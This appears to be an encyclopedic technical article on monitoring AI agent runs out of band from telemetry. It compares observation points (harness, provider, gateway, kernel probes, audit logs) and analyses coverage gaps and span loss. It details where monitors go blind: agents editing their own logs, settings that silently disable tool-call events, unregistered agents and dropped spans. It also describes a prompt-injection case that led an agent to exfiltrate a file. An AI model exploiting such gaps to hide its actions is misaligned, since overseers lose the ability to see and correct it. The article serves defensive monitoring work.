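# Out-of-Band Monitoring of AI Agent Runs from Telemetry

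## What out-of-band monitoring is, and how it differs from checking requests inline

Out-of-band monitoring of AI agents means checking an agent's work from the records it leaves behind, without making the agent wait for the check. The usual alternative is an inline monitor, which can hold, change or refuse an agent's action before it takes effect. An organisation can run both at once. The out-of-band monitor may be a program with fixed rules, a second language model or a person reading logs. All of these work from telemetry, which consists of the events, logs, measurements and traces that a running system emits about itself or that other systems record about it.

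### An agent run and its records

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that sends the model its prompts, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness makes a model call by sending the model a prompt that contains the user's instruction. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the contents of a file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. Bolin calls everything from instruction to final message a turn, and notes that a turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. "Agent run"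 is a more general term for much the same thing, covering every model call and tool call in one task from instruction to end.

The model itself cannot run a command. It outputs a request as text, and nothing happens until the harness acts on that text, except with tools that the model provider runs on its own servers. A check can therefore run between the request and the action. The request path is the route that a model call or tool call must travel before it takes effect. Model calls go from the harness to the provider, sometimes through a gateway, a server that forwards an organisation's traffic to the models and tools it uses. Tool calls go from the harness to the operating system or a remote service. An inline monitor is on the request path, while an out-of-band monitor is outside it and reads a copy or log of the calls that passed along it.

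These records often take the form of a trace, which links the spans from one run. A span is the record of a single timed step. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, records each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and token usage and durations as metrics. Ordinary web services also produce traces, but fixed interfaces largely determine what those services can send each other. An agent generates its inputs as it runs. *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out that an agent's trace therefore has to include what the agents and tools generated at each step, as well as the path between them.

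The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as names for the same complete record. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes "monitoring" the first of four stages, followed by anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution, so judging the data comes later. Others use the word for the component that judges the data, which is the more useful sense when discussing what a monitor can do about an agent.

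### An example run

Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to update one dependency, a third-party library the project relies on. The run takes four model calls and five tool calls.

| Model call | What the model returns | What the harness then does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two requests for information | Tool call 1: read the file that lists the project's dependencies. Tool call 2: fetch the library's release notes |
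| 2 | An edit and a shell command | Tool call 3: change the version number in the file. Tool call 4: run the package manager's install command |
| 3 | A shell command | Tool call 5: run the project's tests |
| 4 | A final message: the library is up to date and the tests pass | Nothing; the run ends |

During tool call 4, the package manager installs the new release of the library and automatically runs its install script, which reads a file of access keys on the engineer's machine and sends it to an outside host. The model issued no instruction to read or send the file. The install command looks the same as it would for a harmless release, the tests pass, and the final message is accurate but incomplete. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the trace has ten spans: one for the agent invocation, four for the model calls and five for the tool calls. The upload happens during the span for tool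 call 4 and has no span of its own.

### Position, waiting and effect

The terms "inline" and "out of band" usually describe three things about a monitor: whether it sits in the request path, whether the agent waits for its verdict, and whether the verdict can change what the agent does. These properties often go together, but they don't have to.

Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs by observing their executions, has treated these matters separately for some time. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report for a European research network, lists them as separate properties: when the monitor operates, where it operates relative to the running system, how tightly the two executions depend on each other, and whether the monitor reacts passively or actively. Three possible arrangements for monitoring a coding agent show why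 the separation matters.

A gateway that only logs is in the request path, just as a firewall is, because every call passes through it. But it doesn't judge or alter the calls, and the agent waits only for them to be forwarded. If the gateway crashes, the calls stop, so the organisation takes on a risk of the inline position without gaining the power to refuse a call. A program that reads the gateway's log afterwards is still an out-of-band monitor. The recorder and the monitor can have different positions, so it helps to ask about each separately.

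A grader can also run in the background, where a second model receives a copy of each tool call and scores it while the agent carries on. Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* describes such an "observe" mode for its product Watcher. The score generally arrives too late to affect the call it concerns, but it may be in time for later ones if someone has connected it to, for example, an alert or a switch that halts the run. In the example, a grader that flagged tool call 4 while model call 3 was under way could prevent the tests and the final message, but it could not bring back the keys.

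A nightly audit reads the day's finished runs. Like the background grader, it doesn't make any agent wait, and the literature has often confused the two. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an asynchronous monitor, which processes events one by one while the system is still running, from an offline monitor, which works from a recording that is generally complete. Offline monitoring suits properties that depend on the whole recording, some of which require reading it backwards, but it finds violations only after the system has stopped. An audit of the example run could lead the engineer to revoke the keys the next morning and keep other agents from installing the same release, but it would come too late to change the run itself.

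| Arrangement | In the request path? | Does the agent wait for a verdict? | What can the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that approves each call | Yes | Yes | The call itself |
| Gateway that only logs | Yes | There is none to wait for | Nothing |
| Background grader | No | No | Later calls, if something acts on the verdict |
| Nightly audit | No | No | Later runs |

How long a system waits for its monitor also varies. Cassar and colleagues arrange monitors on a scale, using the example of a toy transaction system in which users must log in before making a transaction. At the synchronous end, an event in any component freezes the entire system until the monitor has finished processing it. In the next arrangement, only the component that produced the event freezes. Further along, components run freely but stop either at checkpoints, so that the monitor can catch up, or only for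 events that could break the rule directly (a transaction, never a login). At the asynchronous end, components never stop. They send a notice of each event to the monitor's buffer and continue. In the example, a component makes an illegal transaction and has already moved on to a login by the time the monitor detects the violation. As expected, experiments they cite show that more control over the system adds more overhead.

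Many coding agents probably belong in the middle of this scale. A harness could wait for a verdict only on shell commands, which would make the monitor inline for tool calls 4 and 5 of the example and out of band for the other three.

### A second meaning of "out of band"

Some writers on agents use "out of band" differently. In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) use it to mean a channel that the agent can neither read nor write. The gateways in their design are out of band in this sense, but a network engineer would call them inline because they sit in the request path and can refuse a call.

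An out-of-band monitor may also read records that the agent can alter. For example, a harness might write its log into the agent's own working directory, where a separate program picks it up at night. That program is outside the request path, but the agent could edit the log before the program reads it. In monitoring, "out of band" means that the monitor reads records outside the request path and the agent does not wait for it. Whether the agent can access those records is a separate property that can't be inferred from the name.

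### Origins in network sensors and in tracing

Network security distinguished inline from out-of-band monitoring long before there were AI agents to monitor. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides network sensors into inline ones, which the traffic must pass through, and passive ones, which monitor a copy. The copy comes from a tap on the cable or from a port on a network switch that has access to the other traffic. Passive sensors are more common, according to InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. NIST generally recommends an inline sensor for blocking attacks and a passive one otherwise, because a passive sensor has no reliable way to keep traffic from its destination. It can send reset packets to both ends of a connection,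 so that each end appears to the other to be closing it, but in many cases the packets arrive too late because the sensor must first detect and analyse the attack. It can also instruct a firewall to block similar traffic from then on. An inline sensor, in turn, can monitor without blocking, since some sensors have a simulation mode that suppresses every blocking action and records when one would have occurred.

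Spans and traces come from a different tradition, the diagnosis of slow web services. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that it was slow might not know which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system Google built to address this. Each span carries its own identifier, its parent's identifier and one shared by the whole trace, which is enough to rebuild the tree of calls between services. Machines write their spans to local files, and background programs collect them into a central store, with a median delay of less than 15 seconds. The paper calls this collection "out-of-band" and gives two reasons for it. First, sending trace data back inside the responses would greatly enlarge them, since a large trace could have thousands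 of spans while a response was often under ten kilobytes. Second, some services reply before their own back ends have finished, so a trace sent with the reply would be incomplete. Neither reason concerns catching misbehaviour, although Google later found Dapper useful for checking whether applications used proper authentication and encryption.

### What the arrangement gains and gives up

The most obvious advantage of out-of-band monitoring is that the monitor can spend any amount of time on each call without delaying the run. Inline checks that take three seconds each would add fifteen minutes to a run with 300 tool calls. Recording the telemetry still adds some overhead, and Ahrendt and colleagues consider a completely non-invasive monitoring framework impossible, but this overhead does not grow with the amount of analysis the monitor does.

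The other advantage of out-of-band monitoring is that the agent keeps working when the monitor fails. The NIST guide warns of a similar difference between network sensors under heavy load: an inline sensor delays or drops traffic that people need, while a passive sensor misses packets without disrupting the network. The drawback is that an out-of-band monitor can fail without any sign of it in the agent's work, and incidents in the missing records then go undetected. An inline monitor that fails either halts the agent, which somebody will notice within minutes, or lets calls through under a rule chosen beforehand.

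With out-of-band monitoring, the operator gives up the ability to refuse a tool call. No out-of-band monitor could have stopped tool call 4, however accurate it was; at best, it could have shortened the time in which a stranger held working keys. An inline monitor could have blocked the call, but the call was a routine install command, and nothing in its text distinguished it from the thousands that do no harm. To have good reason to refuse it, the monitor would have needed information about the new release of the library.

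## Where the records of a run are made, and what each place can see

When the package manager in the example run sent the engineer's access keys to an outside host, no span was added to the trace. Another record of the upload may exist, because a run passes through several pieces of software and each can keep its own log. A place where software makes such a record is called an observation point. An AI agent has five main ones: the harness, the model provider's servers, a gateway, the operating system, and the systems the agent acts upon, such as a code host or a database. Even a good monitor that reads records from only one of these points will miss any activity that doesn't pass through that point.

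### The harness

The harness handles both the model calls and the tool calls, so its log connects the events of a run better than any other record. It can show which instruction led to which model call and which response led to which tool call. It also covers permission decisions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an event for each decision to accept or reject a tool call, with a field for the decision's source (a setting, a script or the user's answer to a prompt). A rejected call never reaches the operating system or an outside service, so their logs would not show that the model had requested it.

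The harness does not record what happens inside each tool. When it runs a shell command, it receives the output and an exit code. If the command starts other programs, the harness has no record of them unless they report to it. Claude Code has a partial remedy. When tracing is on, it passes each shell command an identifier for the current span, and any program that looks for the identifier can attach its own spans to the same trace. This covers only programs that cooperate, which may well include a company's build tool but not an install script written to steal keys.

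The record also depends on where in the software the recorder is attached. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on top of Claude Code, starts a Claude Code process that produces the telemetry; the SDK produces none itself. LangChain, which makes software for building and tracing agents, offers a wrapper for agents that Anthropic hosts. The wrapper records the main session's events but not those of subagents, the helper agents that do parts of the task for the main agent. A reader could easily mistake that trace for a record of the whole run.

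Whoever deploys the harness controls its record. For a coding agent, that may be an administrator who chooses the settings for a whole company or an engineer who configures one laptop. Either way, the record often starts on a machine where the agent can run commands, so it needs some protection.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give harnesses a common set of names, so that each agent doesn't need its own monitor. The span for an agent invocation has the operation name `invoke_agent` and gives the agent's name and identifier. The span for a model call, usually named `chat`, gives the model requested, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped. The span for a tool call, `execute_tool`, gives the tool's name and an identifier for the call, which lets a monitor match the call to the model's request for it.

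Coralogix, a vendor of monitoring software, lists the attributes a developer should find on the span of a finished call to a Claude model. `gen_ai.request.model` contains the model's name, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` contain the token counts, and `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` contains the value `end_turn`. In the example run, only model call 4 would have `end_turn`, since the other three ended with tool requests.

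None of this includes the text the model read or wrote. The conventions also define optional attributes for messages, tool arguments and tool results, but instrumentation that follows the conventions leaves them out by default. A monitor working from the default spans could tell that tool call 4 was a shell command, how long it ran and whether it failed, but not which command it was. The standard setting for capturing messages is `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, but Coralogix warns that OpenLLMetry, a library for tracing calls to Anthropic's models, uses a different one. An administrator who sets only the standard one may be wrong about what that library records.

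The conventions are also still moving. Through 2025 OpenTelemetry classed them as being in development, which means that names can change between versions, and some have. Anthropic's documentation notes that the attribute for tokens written to a cache has gone by two names, and advises readers to use whichever one their storage system expects. (Providers cache the unchanged part of a prompt so that they needn't process it again on every call.)

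Even a stable standard would help only where products follow it. Claude Code exports its data through OpenTelemetry's protocol but does not set the standard token attributes. Its own input token field excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, while the standard attribute should include them. A call with 3,000 new tokens and 90,000 cached ones would appear as 3,000 in Claude Code's field and 93,000 under the standard. An alert for unusually large prompts that was designed for one count would fire far too often or far too rarely on the other.

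### What Claude's products export

Claude Code and Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app that works with a user's files and connected services, show what harness telemetry looks like in practice. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and monitoring company, collected events from both. He lists five event types that the two products had in common:

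| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | An instruction from the user |
| `api_request` | A model call: model, cost, token counts, duration |
| `api_error` | A failed model call, with its error message and status code |
| `tool_decision` | Whether a tool call got permission, and from what source |
| `tool_result` | A finished tool call: tool, success or failure, duration |

That list is now out of date. Anthropic's current documentation lists a sixth type for Cowork, which records the text of the model's responses, and more than 25 types for Claude Code. Many of the added types record events in the harness itself, such as a plug-in loading, a subagent finishing or a change to the permission rules. The original five still cover most of what happens in a short run. The dependency update would produce one `user_prompt`, four `api_request`, five `tool_decision` and five `tool_result`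 events, plus a response event for at least the final message.

Claude Code's telemetry is off until someone configures it, and by default its events omit the text of prompts and responses and the arguments of tool calls. The `tool_result` event for tool call 4 would record that the shell tool succeeded, how many milliseconds it ran, and the sizes of its input and result in bytes. With the extra detail switched on, the event would also include the whole install command.

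Cowork's defaults have changed. Niemi wrote that it included full details automatically, but Anthropic now says that current versions send only metadata unless an administrator asks for more, and that some older versions send content. A company running a mix of versions could therefore receive full prompts from some laptops and only metadata from others. Defaults also differ between products. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* says that Claude's add-ins for Microsoft Office send a full audit trail, including prompts and tool inputs and outputs.

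Claude Code can also export traces, but this feature is in beta and off by default. Each user prompt starts a root span, with model calls and tool calls beneath it. Every tool span has two child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution, so the example run would have 20 spans instead of the ten under the OpenTelemetry conventions.

In October 2026, Anthropic extended trace export to agents that other developers build on its models. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) announced traces from the Messages API, which developers use to call the models; from Anthropic's software development kits; and from Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosted agents. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the feature launched as a public beta. By early November, Databricks MLflow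 was also a supported destination, according to *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026).

An organisation can combine these traces with those from Claude Code. When Claude Code traces a run and connects directly to Anthropic's API, it sends a trace identifier with each model call and records the identifier that comes back. This links the spans on the engineer's machine to the trace on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code does not send the trace identifier to third-party providers.

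Recording a run is only half of out-of-band monitoring. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code emits the raw event stream and leaves it to the customer's own systems to detect anomalies, compare sessions and send alerts.

### The model provider's servers

The provider receives the full text of every model call, whatever the customer's telemetry settings, because the model cannot run without it. This text also includes second-hand evidence of tool calls that run elsewhere, in the form of the request for a tool call and the result as reported by the harness. Model call 3 of the example would contain both the install command and whatever the package manager printed. If that was only "1 package updated", the provider would have no sign of an upload.

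A provider that hosts the agent can record more of the run. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング* ("Session tracing"), a page of its Japanese documentation for Managed Agents, describes a timeline of each session that shows the content and token usage of its events, and the details of every tool call and its result. Only developers and administrators can open the timeline, but software can also fetch the raw events through the API. When the harness runs on the customer's machine, the provider has no comparable record of tool execution. If a harness divides its model calls between two providers, each has only part of the conversation.

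The provider decides what to keep in its record and what customers can obtain from it, within its contracts and the law. Unlike any one customer, it could also compare runs across customers, and might notice the same poisoned release note appearing in many companies' prompts on the same day.

### Who receives the raw reasoning

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, appears first on the provider's servers, so only the provider is sure to have had the raw text, at least briefly. Most customers have not received the full text. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, its API normally returned a summary of their reasoning, and OpenAI's API offered summaries but withheld the raw reasoning. Terms can differ by model and contract, so an organisation would have to check what it gets from the model it uses.

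A monitor that reads the harness's telemetry may get even less. Claude Code's event for model responses includes the text of the answer but not the thinking. Claude Code can also export the full body of every request and response, but it always removes the thinking from these too, so an organisation could turn on every kind of content capture and still have no reasoning in its telemetry.

Recorders between the harness and the provider can capture a little more, because they can copy whatever reasoning the provider returned, though that may be only a summary. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep everything the model writes. So it matters a lot who would monitor an agent's chain of thought, because the provider of a closed model can read the raw text and the customer often can't.

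### A gateway

A gateway records the calls that an organisation routes through it. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a commercial example, in public preview, that logs each model call as an OpenTelemetry span. It does the same for calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A tool call's span includes the identity behind the call and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused for breaking a policy. The calling program needs no instrumentation, so a forgotten scheduled script gets the same kind of record as a modern coding agent.

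However, the gateway can log the forgotten script, or any other program, only if it contacts the provider through the gateway. Tools that run on the engineer's own machine appear in the log only as text inside the next model call. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* recommends sending the harness's spans to the gateway as well, for example so that an engineer can see which shell command took most of an agent's time. The gateway accepts these spans only after an administrator turns the feature on, and capturing the text of model calls is a further option.

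The main advantage of a gateway is that the organisation running it controls the record. The organisation has one log for many agents and providers, in a format it chose, and can store it on machines the agents can't access.

The Redpanda Agentic Data Plane, designed by Akidau and colleagues, takes this arrangement furthest. One gateway handles model calls and another handles MCP tool calls. Agents message each other only through a broker, a server that stores and forwards messages. The platform attaches a trace identifier in a standard header at every hop, so it can join the records into one trace without the agent's help. It saves the result in a transcript store with its own access rules. The gateways that make the transcripts are in the request path, but a monitor can read the transcripts from outside it. The monitor could itself be an agent, with access only to the transcripts someone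 had granted it.

Agents can't easily bypass the model gateway because they never hold the provider's key. They have credentials that only the gateway accepts, and the gateway forwards their calls to the provider.

Akidau and colleagues treat the model, the process it runs in and any external tool as untrusted, and assume that an agent may try to suppress records of its own actions. They trust the gateways, the message broker, the system that checks identities, the transcript store and the administrators, and assume that the administrators wrote the right policies. Their design depends on this division of trust and does not defend against a dishonest platform operator.

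The paper demonstrates the system with three agents that research markets, decide on trades and place orders for several clients. A person approves orders above a set value. The demonstration shows that such a system can be built, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it works, such as the added delay, the share of actions that reached the transcripts, or the results of attempts to get around the gateways.

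The paper says the trace records what each agent "saw, decided, and did", but the agents in the demonstration ran on Google's cloud, outside the platform. If one of them had opened a local file or made a direct network connection, neither gateway would have recorded it. The paper also says that an agent cannot avoid human approval by misreporting the value of an order, because the check comes after the agent has finished. But the platform compares the threshold with an estimate the agent supplied, and the paper describes no independent calculation, so a gateway could accurately record a false value.

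### The operating system

Every local program has to go through the operating system to start a process, open a file or connect to another machine, so a recorder at this level can capture the upload in the example run. Ordinary system monitoring has long recorded such events, but not the task they were part of. It would record that a process opened a file of keys, but many legitimate programs on that machine open the same file every day.

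*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine such events with the text of the model calls. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that checks that small programs are safe and then runs them inside the kernel. The tool needs no changes to the harness.

AgentSight first captures the traffic between the harness and the model provider. They encrypt what they send each other, so a copy taken from the network would be unreadable. AgentSight therefore attaches probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. The harness passes prompts to `SSL_write` for encryption and gets decrypted responses from `SSL_read`, so the probes can copy both as plain text. Providers often stream a response in pieces, which AgentSight puts back together.

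Other probes record kernel events, including new processes, opened files and network connections. A busy machine produces far too many of these to keep, so AgentSight builds a process tree containing the agent and every process descended from it. Its filter runs in the kernel and discards events from outside the tree before they add much overhead.

This leaves a stream of text and a stream of actions, and AgentSight has to identify which text led to which actions. It uses the process tree to link an action to the agent, even through several generations of child processes. It uses a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds to link the action to the model response just before it. Argument matching looks for filenames, web addresses or commands that appear both in a response and in a later system call.

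Finally, AgentSight formats the linked events as a log and gives them to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written explanation and a confidence score. The review runs in the background.

In the example, a monitor would rely almost entirely on the process tree to link the events to the agent. The harness started a shell, the shell started the package manager, and the package manager started the install script, so the opening of the key file and the connection to the outside host both belong to the agent's tree. The time window would probably have closed before the script ran, because the package manager had to download the release first. Argument matching would find nothing, since the model never wrote the name of the key file.

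Zheng and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they write that their signals together "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and operations. The process tree shows that the install command led to the upload, but it can't show that the model intended the upload, and here the model did not. Links inferred from timing and matching words are reasonable guesses, but some will be wrong, for example when a background process in the tree opens a file just after a response arrives.

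The paper measures the cost of recording on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of less than 3% overhead is based on the mean of 2.9%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Three runs are also very few for measuring overhead. Model response times vary from call to call, and the paper gives no spread, so the extra 1.1 seconds in the writing task might be mostly noise. Still, the figures suggest that the overhead is small.

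The evidence on detection is weaker because it consists of three case studies without error rates. In one, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server while building a C project. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. In another, an agent kept repeating a failing web search. In the last, six coding agents got in each other's way over locked files. These cases show that the combined record can contain what a reviewer needs, but not how often the second model would miss an attack or raise an alarm over an ordinary install command.

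Recording at this level also has gaps. The probes must match the encryption library, and some programs, usually including those written in Go, come with their own encryption code. The process tree doesn't include actions that the agent asks an already running service, such as a container manager, to perform. If a tool runs on a remote server, only the connection to that server can be recorded from the local kernel.

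Control belongs to whoever administers the machine, which for a work laptop could be the company's security team. If an agent runs in somebody else's cloud, the customer may have no right to load anything into the kernel.

### The systems acted upon

An agent that changes something outside its own machine usually leaves an entry in another system's log. A code host records a push, a database can log a query, and a cloud provider's audit log records who created a server or changed a permission. These entries are the closest thing to direct evidence that the change happened. For example, a database's log can show that a table was deleted, when the harness's log might show only that the agent sent the request.

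The cloud provider's audit logs also cover what happens after the run. If the stranger who received the engineer's keys used them the following week, the logs could show it, although the harness, the gateway and the local operating system would have finished recording by then. For the same reason, the audit log is the only one of the five recording points that could reveal the theft to an organisation that had kept no telemetry from its agents.

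Such logs tend to be incomplete by default, because full logging is expensive. Amazon's CloudTrail records administrative operations as standard, but it records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does not log the text of ordinary successful queries unless an administrator changes a setting. Even when an operation is logged, the record contains a credential, a time and the operation, but not the instruction or reasoning behind it.

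The credential can also be misleading about who acted. When a developer starts a session, Claude Code has no service account of its own, and according to Anthropic's documentation, its telemetry attributes commands and file edits to the developer. A code host will likewise attribute a push to the developer if it was made with the developer's credentials. When people use Claude from a shared Slack channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation. This separates the agent's work from any one employee's, but doesn't show who asked for the work. The Redpanda design gives each agent its own credential, which at least distinguishes the agents from one another.

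Matching an entry to a particular run requires a shared identifier, such as the hash of a Git commit, which is computed from the commit's contents and history. When Claude Code makes a commit with detailed logging on, its `tool_result` event includes the hash, and the code host stores the commit under the same hash. For most other actions, an analyst has to rely on times and credentials, which becomes harder when several agents work under one account.

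Each system's operator controls its log, and the customer sees only what the operator offers. In the example run, the outside host that received the keys may have kept a detailed record of the upload, but the host belongs to the thief, so the customer can't expect to see that record.

### The example run, from each observation point

The table below assumes that the organisation has turned on content capture wherever it can and records activity on the engineer's machine with a tool like AgentSight. Model calls go through the organisation's gateway, while the tools run locally.

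| Observation point | The four model calls | The five tool calls | The upload of the keys | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, answers, token counts and durations; in Claude Code's exports, no reasoning | Each command or file path, the permission decision, the output and the duration | Nothing beyond the duration of tool call 4 | The organisation or the engineer |
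| Provider's servers | Full prompts and responses, including the raw reasoning | The requests, and the results as the harness reported them | Nothing, unless the package manager printed something about it | The provider |
| Gateway | Prompts and responses as they passed, with whatever reasoning the provider returned | The same second-hand text as the provider | Nothing, unless the package manager printed something about it | The organisation |
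| Operating system | Prompts and responses, if the probes fit the encryption library | The processes, files and connections behind each call | The opening of the key file and the connection to the outside host, both linked to tool call 4 | The machine's administrator |
| Systems acted upon | Nothing | A request for the release notes and a download of the new release | At the time, a record only on the thief's host; later, any logged use of the keys | Each system's operator |

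## Runs and events that never reach the monitor

A monitor can evaluate only the runs whose records it receives, and many ordinary faults can keep a record from arriving. Coverage is the share of runs, or of actions within runs, whose records the monitor both receives and examines.

### Coverage as a chain

For the monitor to examine a run, the organisation has to know about the run and have instrumented it, the records have to arrive, and someone's rule has to select them. Coverage is therefore a product:

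coverage = k × d × s

Coverage is k × d × s, where k is the share of all runs that the organisation knows about and has instrumented, d is the share of those whose records arrive, and s is the share of the arrivals that the monitor examines. If k is 95%, d is 98% and s is 50%, coverage is about 47%. An analyst has to measure d and s on the runs that passed the previous step. For example, they can't use the delivery rate of servers in a data centre to estimate that of laptops on hotel wifi.

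The product is correct for all runs taken together, but it can be badly wrong for the runs that matter, because the ones that drop out are seldom a random selection. Take an imaginary company with 10,000 runs, 100 of which use custom setups that engineers built themselves:

| | Standard setup | Custom setups | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Instrumented | 9,900 | 20 | 9,920 |
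| Records arrive | 9,801 | 10 | 9,811 |
| Monitor examines | 9,801 | 10 | 9,811 |
| Coverage | 99% | 10% | 98.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives an overall coverage of 98.1% (99.2% × 98.9% × 100%). Suppose that ten runs go wrong, five in each group. On average, the monitor would examine 4.95 of the first five and 0.5 of the second five, or about 55% of the bad runs. It would miss four or five of the ten, while someone who relied on the 98.1% figure would expect it to miss none.

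More generally, let b₁, b₂ and so on be the shares of the bad runs that fall in each group, and C₁, C₂ and so on the coverage of each group. Then:

coverage of bad runs = b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + …

Nobody knows in advance how common bad runs are in each group, but an organisation can report coverage group by group to show where a bad run would go unnoticed. Engineers often build a custom setup because the standard one blocks something they want to do, so permissions they would rather not ask for may be more common in custom setups. But some custom setups are prototypes with no access to anything important.

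The share of actions that reach the monitor can also differ a lot from the share of runs that arrive complete. If each of the 300 tool-call spans in a long run had an independent 99% chance of arriving, all 300 would arrive only 5% of the time. Real losses tend to cluster when a server or network link fails, so more than 5% of such runs would arrive complete, and a few would lose many spans.

### Runs with no records

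OpenAI uses a language model to review the finished sessions of its internal coding agents. In March 2026 it said that less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups, and that it was working to close the gap, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It had by then monitored tens of millions of runs over five months.

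OpenAI put the missing share of traffic below 0.1%. If "traffic" means runs, that is fewer than 10,000 of every ten million. If OpenAI was counting tokens or model calls, more runs could be missing, because many short local runs can add up to little traffic.

How much the 10,000 missing runs matter depends on what happens in them. About 1,000 of the monitored conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, which is at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. At that rate, the missing runs would contain about one such case. If such cases were fifty times as common in custom setups, the missing runs would contain about fifty.

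OpenAI also has an advantage in working out the share because it runs the models. It can probably count every model call on its servers, including calls from setups that nobody reported to the monitoring team. Most organisations have no such total, so an agent they don't know about is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of their coverage.

A run can also go missing because a setting doesn't apply where the administrator assumed it did. Anthropic's documentation describes several places to configure telemetry for its agents, each with a different reach:

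| Where the administrator configures it | Sessions it reaches | Sessions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A managed settings file on each user's machine | Claude Code on that machine | Cloud sessions |
| Server-managed settings | Claude Code on users' machines and in most cloud sessions | Claude Tag sessions, in which people use Claude from a shared channel |
| The variables of one cloud environment | Sessions in that environment, including Claude Tag | All others |
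| The monitoring form for Cowork | Cowork sessions | Claude Code, both in the terminal and in the desktop app's Code tab |

An administrator who fills in the Cowork form will receive events from Cowork but not from the Code tab of the same app. Cloud sessions also need network rules that let them reach the organisation's collector, the program that gathers telemetry and forwards it to storage.

Users can also opt out, sometimes without meaning to. A code repository can contain Claude Code settings that turn off a type of record, such as events, unless the administrator or the person starting Claude Code has already set that option. These settings can't turn telemetry on or redirect it. In the example run, one line in the project's repository could have turned off the events for all five tool calls. A developer can do the same in personal settings. Administrators can prevent both by fixing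 the exporter as well as the destination in managed settings, but the exporter is easy to overlook.

None of these settings helps with an agent that nobody has registered, such as a script that an engineer left running on a schedule with a personal access key. Even people who build monitoring tools leave gaps. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of six agents for working with telemetry and lists five that start a tracing library. The list omits the sixth, which generates schemas for data queries.

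Subagents can be missing from telemetry even when the main agent's telemetry works, as with LangChain's wrapper for hosted agents. Anthropic says Claude Code nests a subagent's model and tool calls under the tool call that started the subagent, so the whole chain appears in one trace. But this applies only to subagents that Claude Code starts through its own Agent tool. If Claude Code starts another company's agent with a shell command, its telemetry may show only a long-running shell command.

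### Records lost on the way

A harness could send each span as soon as it ends, but the many small network requests would add overhead. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the libraries that programs use to make spans, also describes a batching processor. When a span ends, the library puts it in a queue in the program's memory. A background task then takes spans from the queue in batches and sends them on, usually to a collector. The defaults are:

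| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Queue size | 2,048 spans, after which the library drops new ones |
| Largest batch | 512 spans |
| Delay between exports | 5 seconds |
| Time limit for one export | 30 seconds |

The library exports early if 512 spans are waiting, but it doesn't start an export until the previous one has returned. If an export fails, the library drops that batch. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets a shorter default delay of one second for log records, which carry events, but Claude Code waits five seconds for both spans and log records.

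Suppose a server runs many agents in one process, which together produce 100 spans a second. The collector stops responding just after the library has emptied its queue by taking a batch of 512. The queue holds 2,048 spans, so it fills in about 20.5 seconds. The export doesn't time out until 30 seconds, so the library drops about 950 new spans in the meantime and then the failed batch of 512, for a total of almost 1,500. Below about 68 spans a second (2,048 ÷ 30), the queue wouldn't fill before the timeout, and only the failed batch would be lost. At 10,000 spans a second, the queue would fill in a fifth of a second.

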